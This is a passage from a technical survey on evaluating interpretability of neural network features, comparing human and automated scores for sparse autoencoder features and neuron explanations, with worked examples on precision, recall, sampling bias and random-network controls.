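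Tests that include an explanation have the same weakness if judges can answer without using it. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, shows that simple rules can do this on standard test data. A person and a scorer might then agree because of how the researcher arranged the passages rather than because they understood the explanation the same way.

Human ratings also depend on what researchers ask people to rate. Zeng and colleagues' scale gives high scores to features whose most strongly activating passages share a pattern without exceptions. A feature that responds perfectly to one word in those passages would get a 5 from both people and GPT-4o, even if most of its weaker activations had nothing to do with that word. To show that a task measures understanding, researchers would have to check whether people who do well on it can also do something else that requires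 understanding, such as predicting activations in a new kind of text.

### Scorers that know more than their readers

The same explanation can get a higher score from a better scorer, as happened when Claude did the simulation. Usually the better model follows the instructions and applies the explanation more accurately, but it could also draw on information that people don't have.

Suppose the explanation of a feature is "drugs that inhibit the enzyme CYP3A4". A strong language model would recognise ketoconazole and clarithromycin as examples, and so would a pharmacist, but most people would not. This explanation is clear, and most people only lack the knowledge to apply it. A vague explanation is more worrying. If the explainer and the scorer are similar models, they might both interpret a phrase more narrowly than people would. The explanation would then score highly, but a person who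 read it would still predict the feature badly.

There is some evidence that models read text in similar ways. In Paulo and Belrose's test, the four larger models' scores had correlations of 0.85 to 0.91 with each other, compared with 0.77 to 0.84 with people. The gap may only reflect greater chance error in the human scores, because people answered 10 to 20 questions per feature and the models answered 100. Bouchacourt and Brison ran their prediction task with three small models, which gave more similar answers when they saw written explanations than when they saw example passages. Across pairs of models and collections of text, correlations between their answers ranged from 0.49 to 0.83 with explanations and from 0.17 to 0.56 with passages. Bouchacourt and Brison did not test whether people would read the same explanations in the same way.

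Other evidence suggests that scorers are not much better than people. GPT-4 was worse than people at simulating neurons in 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was worse at finding intruding passages. Across 30 features in *C2R*, GPT-5-mini and the annotators gave different answers to 2.7% of the questions on average, so their average accuracy can't have differed by more than 2.7 percentage points. But the annotators worked from explanations they had written themselves, and might have done worse with the language model's.

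Vague wording is already a problem. Atkinson and Feucht point out that many of the best-scoring explanations for GPT-2's neurons are extremely vague. Huang and colleagues consider training explainer models to write in a more precise subset of English, but object that people would need training to read it and that a programming language might work better. Boggust and colleagues' success with structured descriptions weakens this objection.

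A direct test would give people and several scorers, from weak to strong, the same model-written explanations and unmarked passages. If stronger scorers kept doing better with explanations that people could not use, the score would no longer measure human understanding. None of the SAE studies in the table reports this comparison. Bouchacourt and Brison came closest, but they compared the clinicians' predictions only with the real activations, and only for features on which a weak scorer had already done well.

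## Whether better fit gives more understandable features

Among Chang and colleagues' topic models, those that predicted text better often had less coherent topics. For neural networks, there are two similar questions. One is whether an SAE's features are easier to understand when it reconstructs a network's activations more accurately. The other is whether the network's own units become easier or harder to understand as the network gets better at predicting text or recognising images. People have judged features in both cases, but most of the evidence about SAEs comes from automated scores alone.

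### Human ratings of better-fitting SAEs

An SAE usually reconstructs activations better when more of its features are active. Researchers therefore compare types of SAE at the same L0, the average number of features active on each token. Gated SAEs, which compute whether a feature is active separately from how strongly, were an early improvement by this standard. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that, in many parts of the networks, Gated SAEs needed only half as many active features as standard SAEs to preserve the language model's predictions equally well.

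Raters then judged features from both types without knowing which type each came from. Five people judged 150 features from SAEs for a Pythia model, and seven judged 192 from SAEs for a Gemma model. They answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked whether each feature had an explanation, mainly for its strongest activations. With these answers scored as 2, 1 and 0, Gated features averaged 0.13 points higher. The 90% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.26, so the two types may be equally clear, but Gated features are unlikely to be much less clear.

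In *Jumping Ahead*, JumpReLU SAEs, which set a feature to zero when it falls below a learned threshold, reconstructed activations better than Gated SAEs and at least as well as TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active. Raters found the three types about equally interpretable, but they gave only 135 answers for each type, so the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points in the share of clear features.

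The same researchers also computed simulation scores for 1,000 features from each of 154 SAEs, and the scores rose slightly from Gated to JumpReLU. The scorer made its predictions on the same passages used to write the explanations, which is an easier test than using new text. *Gemma Scope* (2024) summarises both experiments as showing "little discernible difference" between the three types.

These ratings don't repeat the topic-model result. Better reconstruction improved people's understanding only slightly, if at all. But both experiments compare designs, so they give little evidence about what happens when one design gets a larger dictionary or a different L0. The human study in *C2R* covered five L0 settings, but with only 30 features, about six per setting.

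### Sparsity and dictionary size, by automated scores

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven types, with dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 features and L0 from 20 to 1,000. They collected no human ratings. Their main measure of fit is the loss recovered,

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the language model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and $H_0$ is its loss when zeros replace them. If these are 2, 2.5 and 12, the SAE recovers 95% of the loss.

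The relation between fit and the automated interpretability score depended on which SAE setting changed. Raising L0 improved the reconstruction, but SAEs with a lower L0 often had higher automated scores. This resembles the topic-model result, where better fit came with less clarity. Enlarging the dictionary generally improved both the loss recovered and the automated score. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, adding topics raised the likelihood, but people found fewer of the intruders.

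Another drawback of larger dictionaries is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on inputs that a more specific feature already covers. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a feature for words starting with S that activates on 95% of them but misses an arbitrary 5%. Absorption got worse with dictionary size for every type of SAE, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, which learn coarse and fine features together in nested dictionaries.

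Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found a related problem. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a feature, asked it for ten similar ones, and measured the feature's sensitivity as the share of new passages that also activated it. Average sensitivity was lower in wider SAEs, across seven SAE variants. To check that the new passages were similar enough to the originals, they showed people 62 that had failed to activate the feature. People rated 79% of these "indistinguishable" from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it.

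Someone who understood a feature's theme would therefore be wrong more often when expecting it to activate in a wide SAE than in a narrow one, even though the wide SAE had the better automated score. However, Tian and colleagues left out features that were too rare or that did not respond reliably to shortened passages. These made up 51% of the features in SAEs with 65,000 features and 79% in those with a million.

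A second automated measure also favours large dictionaries, but it is weak evidence. Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, compared feature activations on pairs of contrasting stories, without using a language model as a judge. Their score depends on the single feature that responds most, and a larger dictionary has more candidates. They also subtracted a penalty for having many active features, and chose the size of the penalty so that their scores would best match those from SAEBench. The resulting correlation of 0.71 is between two automated measures, and no people took part in the comparison.

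Across types of SAE, better fit does not consistently go with more understandable features. Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations less well than TopK SAEs, but Karvonen and colleagues found them best on five of eight measures, including absorption. Two of those five measures are now doubtful, because *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) showed that scores on them can get worse as an SAE trains for longer. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) also reports SAEs that preserve a language model's predictions about equally well but differ in absorption.

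In *Tree SAE* (2026), an SAE based on matching pursuit, which picks features one at a time, had the best reconstruction of the types tested but the lowest automated interpretability score. It is the closest counterpart to the correlated topic model, which predicted best but had the least coherent topics. The Tree SAE, however, reconstructed activations much better than a Matryoshka SAE and scored equally well on automated interpretability. Without human ratings, it is hard to know whether readers would see a difference in interpretability in either comparison.

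### How wrong features can fit better

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows why reconstruction can favour worse features. Suppose "Christmas" and "snow" are two true features at right angles to each other, and an SAE may use only one feature at a time. In 80% of passages both are active with strength 1, and in the other 20% only "Christmas" is. An SAE with the two correct features has to leave one out whenever both are active, which gives a squared error of 1 in those passages and an average of 0.8 overall. A mixed feature halfway between them has no error when both are active and a squared error of 0.5 when only "Christmas" is, for an average of 0.1.

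In their own experiment, they made artificial activations from 50 known features, with an average of 11 active at a time. They trained one SAE with an L0 of 5 and built another by hand with the correct features and the same L0. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73 and the correct one had 4.88, so a researcher comparing them by reconstruction would have rejected the correct one. They also prove that whenever L0 is below the true number of active features, training leads away from the correct dictionary, even if it starts there.

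This experiment didn't test human understanding, since the artificial features had no meaning. Mixed features might also be fairly easy to understand when the concepts are as closely related as Christmas and snow. But the SAEs mixed negatively correlated features too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a feature for French poetry could contain a negative Harry Potter component just because the two rarely occur together.

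Chanin's paper concludes that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0, but the automated scores of Karvonen and colleagues tend to be higher when L0 is low. If both results hold for real language models, the automated score may be higher for features that mix several concepts. This could happen because the strongest activations of a mixed feature can still share a clear theme, and the SAEBench score relies heavily on strong activations. Chanin could not check the automated score against known features, because artificial features have no concepts that a language model could describe.

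### Choosing the image that activates a unit

The largest human experiments on this question used image models. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether people understand the units of larger and more accurate models better. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least. They then chose which of two new images activates it more, so guessing would score 50%. If the first nine images all contained stripes and the other nine were plain, a participant should choose a striped awning over a white bowl.

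The study covered 767 units in nine models, with about 30 people per unit. Over 1,900 people gave more than 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed every quality check. The models had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, and their training sets ranged from one million to 400 million images. Their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard classification benchmark, ranged from about 60% to 85%.

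People chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. They did slightly better with GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest model, than with the newest designs. Participants scored lower when they saw synthetic images made to activate the unit instead of photographs, and with these images their scores seemed to fall as the models became more accurate. The main result is weaker than the one for topic models. Better models did not have clearer units, although their units were not noticeably less clear when people saw photographs.

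A score of 80% also overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new images in the main test were among those that activated the unit most and least. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test for two models with slightly less extreme images, taken from the 99th percentile of activation, and scores dropped sharply. With synthetic examples, scores fell almost to chance.

In 2024 Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the test. A program measures how similar each new image is to the strongly activating examples, *E*⁺, and to the weakly activating ones, *E*⁻. If *q*⁺ is the correct new image and *q*⁻ the other, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

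$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[(s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-)) - (s(q^-,E^+) - s(q^-,E^-))\big]\Big)$$

where *s* is the average similarity, σ turns any number into a probability, and α sets how confident the program is. Suppose the correct image has similarities of 0.6 and 0.3 to the two sets, and the other has 0.35 and 0.45. The differences are 0.3 and −0.1, so the bracket is 0.4 and the program favours the correct image. A unit's score is the average probability over 20 such questions.

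This score has been checked against people more thoroughly than most automatic measures of interpretability, and it agreed well with them. Its correlation with the earlier human results was 0.80 for single units, close to the maximum of 0.82 that chance errors in the human data would allow, and 0.98 for model averages. The researchers also used it to pick the easiest and hardest units they could find in two models, and tests with 236 new participants confirmed the predictions.

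Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million units in 835 models and found that units in the more accurate models were less interpretable, with a correlation of about −0.5. During the training of one model, the interpretability score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then fell while accuracy kept improving. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones.

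This is the clearest parallel to the topic-model result, but people judged units from only nine of the 835 models. NPMI also agreed well with human ratings before researchers applied it to models it hadn't been tested on. In a smaller analysis, the automated score showed no systematic difference between an image model's original units and SAE features. In language models, features do better than neurons with both crowdworkers and automated scoring, so either image models are different or the score misses a difference.

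### Pointing to a feature and describing it

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the image-choice test. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which contain little information about what activates it. People should then have scored the 50% expected from guessing, but they scored 60% for ResNet-50 and 54% for ViT-B/32, two of the models from the 2023 study. They probably did this by rejecting the new image that looked more like the weakly activating examples. In the original test, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. ViT-B/32 therefore beat its new baseline by about 27 points and ResNet-50 by about 23, which reverses their order. The automated version also uses similarity to the weakly activating examples, so its ranking of 835 models may have the same problem.

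Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tasks that participants couldn't solve by eliminating a wrong image, and used SAE features instead of single units. In both tasks, participants see nine images that activate a feature, with heatmaps showing where it activates, and a synthetic image. In the first task, they click where they expect the feature to activate in a new image. In the second, they describe the feature in a sentence.

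A click at a spot with average activation scores 50, and a click at the strongest spot scores 100. For example, if the average activation is at the 70th percentile of the heatmap, a click at the 85th percentile is halfway to the top and scores 75. A program scores each description for plausibility by comparing it with the activating parts of the images.

The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people and 545 to 1,305 features per model. Of the six models, two learned from labelled images (supervised training) and four are foundation models, which learned from images with captions or from images alone.

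| Model | Training | Pointing score | Description plausibility | SAE reconstruction (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.715 |
| ViT-S | Supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.715 |
| CLIP | Foundation | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.726 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.821 |
| SigLIP | Foundation | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.896 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.802 |

All four foundation models scored lower than ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on both tasks. The gap was about 6 to 15 points for pointing and at most 0.02 for descriptions, but random pairs of descriptions and images score 0.19, so the useful range for description scores is narrow. People were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, although they were worst at locating those features.

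Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is unrelated to how well a model performs, but six models are too few to establish this. With that many, only a correlation stronger than about 0.8 would be statistically significant. The correlations with ImageNet accuracy were −0.48 for pointing and −0.60 for plausibility. With a benchmark for dividing images into objects and regions, they were −0.54 and −0.77, and with a third benchmark they were close to zero. These results are consistent with no relation or with a moderate negative one like that in the automated study.

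A more capable model can have features that are easier for people to understand. DINOv3 is more capable than its predecessor, DINOv2, and scored almost nine points higher on pointing. DINOv3's training encourages features that respond to small regions of an image. People generally found such features easier, and the correlation between how local a model's features were and its pointing score was 0.91.

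Across the six models, people tended to do worse on features from SAEs that fitted better. Reconstruction (last column of the table) has a Spearman correlation of −0.77 with the pointing score and −0.94 with plausibility. This resembles the topic-model result, but each SAE reconstructs the activations of a different network, and some networks' activations may be both easier to reconstruct and harder to understand. The SAEs for ViT-S and ViT-B also fit equally well, yet their pointing scores differ by 5.7 points.

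Chang and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting all their models to the same documents. The equivalent for SAEs would be to train several SAEs on the same activations, with different dictionary sizes and L0 settings, and have people judge the features. The Gated and JumpReLU experiments come closest, but with 342 and 405 ratings, they could only have detected fairly large differences.

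## Explanations that are too broad or too narrow

A badly wrong explanation can still get a high automated score if the test passages don't expose its mistakes or the formula gives them almost no weight.

### A wrong explanation with a nearly perfect score

EleutherAI discusses a feature, taken from Gao and colleagues, that activates on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad. It has perfect recall, because every activating passage contains "stop", but low precision. The explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. It has perfect precision but lower recall.

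Suppose that 100 passages in a million activate the feature, and that 1,000 contain "stop", including those 100. The broad explanation then has a precision of 0.1, so a person who used it to predict which passages activate the feature would be wrong about nine in ten of the passages they picked.

A detection test with 100 activating passages and 100 random inactive ones would rarely reveal this. The scorer correctly accepts all the activating passages. Only 900 of the 999,900 inactive passages contain "stop", so there is a 91% chance that none of the 100 random ones does. Average accuracy is 99.95%.

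Now suppose that "don't" comes before "stop" in half of the activating passages. The narrow explanation misses the other half, so its accuracy on the same test is only 75%. The table compares the two explanations on the test and on all million passages. It includes the F1 score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

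| Measure | Broad, all passages | Narrow, all passages | Broad, test | Narrow, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.999 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 0.32 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.58 |

The broad explanation scores higher on every measure in the test, but the narrow one scores clearly higher on F1 and correlation when they are computed on all million passages. The broad explanation still has the higher balanced accuracy on all the passages, so adding more text to the test would not correct the ranking by that measure.

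Simulation has a similar problem. EleutherAI points out that a scorer could mark every "stop" as active and still get a high correlation, because the test passages rarely include the word in other contexts.

### Measures that miss rare mistakes

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested which formulas can detect such mistakes. Their first example uses an imaginary neuron that activates only on pets, and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The table shows scores for four explanations of this neuron. IoU (intersection over union) is the number of pictures that both fit the explanation and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

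| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall is the same for "pet" and "animal", and precision is the same for "pet", "dog" and "cat". Only IoU distinguishes the correct explanation, "pet", from all the others.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two tests. Both start with labels that mark which inputs contain a unit's correct concept. The missing-labels test removes half of the positive labels at random, to imitate an explanation that is too narrow. The extra-labels test doubles the number of positive labels by adding new ones at random, to imitate an explanation that is too broad. A good measure should give a lower score on both tests. A measure passed if its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, dropped by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units. The units included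 real ones from image and language models and simulated ones that matched their concepts perfectly.

Five of the 18 measures passed both tests: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages precision over different thresholds for the scorer's confidence. Recall never dropped in the extra-labels test, and precision dropped for only 46% of real units in the missing-labels test. Accuracy and Spearman correlation failed both tests. Balanced accuracy and AUROC failed the extra-labels test.

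Most of the failures occur because the units are rarely active. If a feature is active on 1% of inputs, doubling the positive labels adds mistakes on another 1%. Accuracy falls by only 0.01, although half of the predicted activations are wrong. F1 falls by a third no matter how rare the feature is, because precision drops from 1 to 0.5 while recall stays at 1. The table shows how much each measure falls for simulated units in the extra-labels test, with correlations rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

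| Measure | Active on 10% of inputs | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.056 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| F1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.334 |
| Correlation, uniform sampling | 0.167 | 0.148 | 0.147 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 0.029 | 0.003 | 0.0002 |

Paulo and colleagues report that most SAE features are active in less than 0.1% of their data, so most belong in the last column or beyond it.

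The last two rows use the same formula on different samples. Uniform sampling gives every input the same chance of selection. For top-and-random sampling, Oikarinen and colleagues took 25 inputs from the most strongly activating 0.2% and 25 at random. The strongly activating inputs already fit the explanation, so extra labels don't change anything there. The random inputs seldom include any of the extra labels. Correlation dropped for 99.9% of real units under uniform sampling but for only 60% under top-and-random sampling.

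This weakness affects several of the scores described earlier. Bills and colleagues used top-and-random sampling for simulation. Detection with equal numbers of activating and inactive passages measures balanced accuracy. When people judge only strongly activating inputs, as in many human studies, their judgments measure only recall. A person and a scorer could therefore agree that an explanation is good because neither was given the text that it wrongly covers.

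Passing the two tests doesn't prove that a measure is good. For example, adding a constant to every activation makes cosine similarity nearly useless, even though the constant doesn't change how well an explanation fits. The extra-labels test may also exaggerate some failures, because real explanations don't cover random extra inputs. For image classes, Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the random labels with the next broader category in WordNet. Both measures still failed, although balanced accuracy then dropped for 65% of units instead of none, and correlation with top-and-random sampling dropped for 70% instead of 47%.

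They also checked how well each measure separated correct from incorrect explanations for units whose meaning they knew. Correlation did best, with an average AUPRC of 0.88, compared with 0.66 for correlation with top-and-random sampling. Most of these were final-layer units, each of which stands for a known category, so the ranking may not hold for SAE features.

### The best explanations of GPT-2's neurons

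Huang and colleagues showed in 2023 that explanations with high simulation scores can still contain serious errors. They randomly sampled 300 neurons with scores of at least 0.8 and tested the explanations' precision and recall separately.

To test precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and write a sentence containing each. They checked whether the neuron activated on those words. To test recall, they searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron, and asked GPT-3.5 whether each fitted the explanation. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and removed the incorrect and ambiguous ones.

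The explanations had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 of 0.56. Randomly paired explanations and neurons had an F1 of zero, so the explanations contained some information about the neurons. But about a third of the inputs that matched an explanation didn't activate the neuron, and half of the inputs that activated the neuron didn't match the explanation. Explanations about the form of words, such as their spelling, had higher precision (0.78) than the rest (0.62).

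F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score. Every neuron in the sample had a simulation score between 0.8 and 1, and within such a narrow range even a useful score might correlate only weakly with F1. Still, among these best-scoring neurons, those with higher scores did not have more accurate explanations.

Huang and colleagues explain how this can happen with an imaginary neuron that activates only on "2000". Suppose its explanation is "years 2000 and 2001", which has a precision of 0.5 if a test covers both years equally. The simulation test uses five strongly activating passages, which all contain "2000", and five random ones. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random ones does.

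Some explanations were too broad and too narrow at once. A neuron explained as "days of the week" activated on a weekday only after the word "on", and it also activated on names such as "Google" and "Facebook" after "on". Another neuron, explained as activating on small or minor changes, activated about as strongly on big or major ones. The researchers inspected 100 explanations with recall errors, and in at least 6 the neuron also activated on the opposite of what the explanation described. In most of the other cases, the neuron also activated on text with no clear relation to its explanation, as one would expect if it had several meanings.

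Combining neurons with similar explanations helped only a little more than combining random ones. Huang and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of several neurons' activations to predict whether an input matched an explanation. F1 was 0.73 with 16 neurons chosen for their similar explanations and 0.69 with 16 random neurons.

Precision also depends on how someone reads the explanation. One of GPT-4's explanations was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks. More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to". The explanation "pizza and related food items" may have low precision if "related" includes all Italian food, but much higher precision if it includes only pizza toppings.

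### Swapping activations

In the second half of their study, Huang and colleagues tested whether neurons affect GPT-2's output as their explanations suggest. They used the interchange intervention, which copies a neuron's activation from one sentence into another. GPT-2 correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron encodes the year, replacing its activation with the one it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001.

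A single neuron rarely controls an answer, so they tested groups. They chose six concepts that cover about 27% of all the explanations: numbers, verbs, locations, people's names, time expressions and plural endings. Each concept had two tasks, such as naming a country's capital or putting a verb in the past tense, and each task had 256 pairs of sentences. For every task, they swapped the activations of a growing share of neurons, starting with those whose explanations GPT-4 judged the best match for the concept. For comparison, they also chose neurons at random and by how closely their activations followed the concept in the test sentences.

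Swapping neurons chosen by GPT-4's explanations changed the model's answers about as often as swapping random ones. Only the neurons chosen for numbers did better than random, and they still had far less effect than neurons chosen by their activations. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best followed the concept accounted for 80% of the effect. The researchers found no task in which swapping one neuron was enough to change the answer.

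GPT-4 had described only the text that activates each neuron, whereas the test measured effects on output. This difference can't fully explain the failure, because the more successful method also chose neurons by what activates them, although it had the advantage of using activations from the test sentences themselves. The result is strong evidence against using these explanations to decide which neurons to edit, and weaker evidence that they describe the neurons' inputs badly.

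### Misleading top examples

A theme in the most strongly activating passages may depend on which collection of text a researcher searches. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a neuron in BERT, an early Google language model, with three apparent meanings. In a set of Quora questions, the sentences that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia sentences, they described historical events and began with dates. In novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

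The researchers then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences drawn from four collections, with two annotators per set. Some sets contained the sentences that most activated a neuron, some contained those that scored highest on a random direction (an arbitrary weighted combination of neurons), and some contained sentences picked at random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
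|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Annotators found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the study gives no confidence intervals. With 25 sets, the 95% interval for neurons runs from about 61% to 91%, so neurons and random directions could still differ moderately.

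Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes:

- BERT represents sentences from different collections in different regions of its activation space, so the extreme sentences in any direction come from a different region in each collection.
- Neighbouring sentences in that space tend to be similar. The top ten for any direction can therefore share a theme just by being close together.
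- People differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator found 56 patterns per hundred sets, while another found 160.

The neurons did have some meaning. Within a single collection, the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 23% to 30% of the neuron-word pairs tested, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. This held in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs. That is still much more than chance would produce in all four, but most of the relations found in one collection did not hold in all the others.

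Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. Oikarinen and colleagues add that looking only at top examples measures recall alone, which would be a problem even with a single dataset.

The choice of passages also affects the explanations that language models write. Paulo and colleagues generated explanations for more than 500 features, using passages from either the strongest activations or the whole activation range. They scored each explanation on passages from every tenth of the range and on random inactive passages. Explanations based only on the top passages were more specific and were better at ruling out inactive passages, but they missed more of the weak activations. Explanations based on the whole range scored higher on average.

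Two features show the trade-off:

| Feature | Passages shown to the explainer | Explanation, in brief | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Buffer" | Strongest | A buffer that separates or protects things | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| "Buffer" | Whole range | Buffers, but also "buff" and "Buffy" | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Food | Strongest | Food, eating and leftovers | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Food | Whole range | Tokens near prepositions, articles and words for quantity | 0.57 | 0.54 |

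The top passages showed only part of what activates the first feature. The weaker passages seem to have made a clear theme harder to see in the second.

A test on top passages alone would have hidden the advantage of sampling the whole range. This may be why Bills and colleagues found that showing GPT-4 the five strongest passages worked best, since their test gave most of its weight to similar passages. Paulo and colleagues' comparison may instead favor explanations based on the whole range. Their inactive passages are random, so an overly broad explanation loses little, and this advantage could shrink with harder examples.

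### Features that miss similar text

An explanation can perfectly describe the passages that activate a feature and still have low precision, because the feature does not activate on other text of the same kind. Tian and colleagues measured this without using explanations.

Their measure, sensitivity, is the share of ten similar new passages that activate the feature. It corresponds to precision as defined here, except that the common theme of the activating passages replaces a written explanation. Paulo and colleagues use "sensitivity" for the share of activating passages that a scorer recognises, which is recall.

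Tian and colleagues compared sensitivity with the SAEBench score for 2,061 features from a Gemma 2 2B SAE with about a million features, and found a correlation of only 0.24. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on SAEBench (at least 13 of 14 answers correct), 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. A reader who expected those 82 features to activate on text similar to their themes would be wrong at least half the time.

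Eight features scored over 0.9 and had a sensitivity of zero. For three of them, the cause may be that the new passages began with the words that should have activated the feature, so no text came before them. Ten passages are also too few to show that a feature never activates on similar text. A feature that activates on 20% of such passages would still show zero sensitivity about one time in ten.

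Only 6% of the high-scoring features in this sample had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less. But Tian and colleagues left out most of the SAE's features, and the share could be quite different among those.

The score was also too low for some features. Tian and colleagues examined features with a sensitivity of at least 0.8 but a score of 0.6 or less, and found that they generally looked interpretable. They attribute the low scores to noise in the automated evaluation. Each feature was scored on 14 windows, so a few wrong answers are enough to produce a low score. A researcher who discarded every low-scoring feature would lose some interpretable ones.

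In this study's early experiments, Tian and colleagues added an automatic explanation to the example passages when they asked for new text. The new text then activated the feature less often, apparently because some of these explanations were also too general.

### Harder tests

Random inactive passages rarely resemble the activating ones, so a better test needs inactive passages that do. In the earlier example, a researcher could replace the 100 random passages with 100 that contain "stop" but don't activate the feature. The broad explanation's accuracy would fall from almost 100% to 50%, while the narrow explanation's would stay at 75%.

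For less obvious themes, EleutherAI tried taking such passages from neighbouring features, whose directions in the model's activations are similar. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier findings that many explanations can't distinguish a feature from its neighbours. Neighbouring features are sometimes active on the same text, though, and EleutherAI's first version didn't fully allow for this. EleutherAI also suggested two ways of editing activating passages. Swapping the active word for a synonym that doesn't activate the feature would show whether the feature depends on that one word or on its meaning, and changing the surrounding text would show whether the context matters.

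A language model can also write new passages from an explanation, as in Huang and colleagues' precision test, but it may write only the most typical examples. Given "the word 'stop'", it might write many sentences with "don't stop" and make the explanation look more precise than it is. Oikarinen and colleagues warn of another problem when researchers compare generated passages with ordinary text and treat all the ordinary text as unrelated. Some of it will fit the explanation too, so treating it as unrelated favours explanations that are too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated text and recall on existing text, then combining the two into F1, as Huang and colleagues did.

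A test of recall should cover the whole range of activation, as Paulo and colleagues do by sampling from every tenth of that range. Otherwise, an explanation that fits only the top passages gets a perfect score. Using several collections of text guards against a theme that exists in only one.

The measure should still work when activations are rare, as correlation and F1 do, but even a good measure can't correct for a biased sample. Uniform sampling removes the bias, but it would take about a million passages to find 100 that activate the "stop" feature. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest oversampling activating inputs and then correcting for this with weights. In the example, each of the 100 random inactive passages would stand for about 10,000 others. The true precision is 0.1, but the estimate would be 1 if none of those 100 passages contained "stop" and about 0.01 if one did.

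A more efficient test would be to draw 100 passages at random from the 1,000 that contain "stop" and count how many activate the feature. About ten would, giving an estimated precision of 0.1 with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.06 to 0.17. A keyword search can find passages containing "stop" in seconds. For a theme such as irony or regret, a language model would have to read a great deal of text to find enough passages that fit, so the test would need much more computation.

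## High scores without learning or reading

An explanation with perfect precision and recall may still describe a feature that the network never learned, because networks with random weights also have features that are easy to explain. Researchers check for this by repeating the whole procedure on a network with random weights. A scorer can also do well without using the explanation if the test's design gives away the answers. Researchers check for this by keeping the features and removing the correct explanations.

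### Scoring features of random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on four altered versions of these models:

- In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix.
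- In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for each token where text enters and leaves the network.
- They also used Pythia's published starting weights, from before any training.
- As a control, they kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred. The word "dog" then had nothing in common from one sentence to the next, so no feature could follow it.

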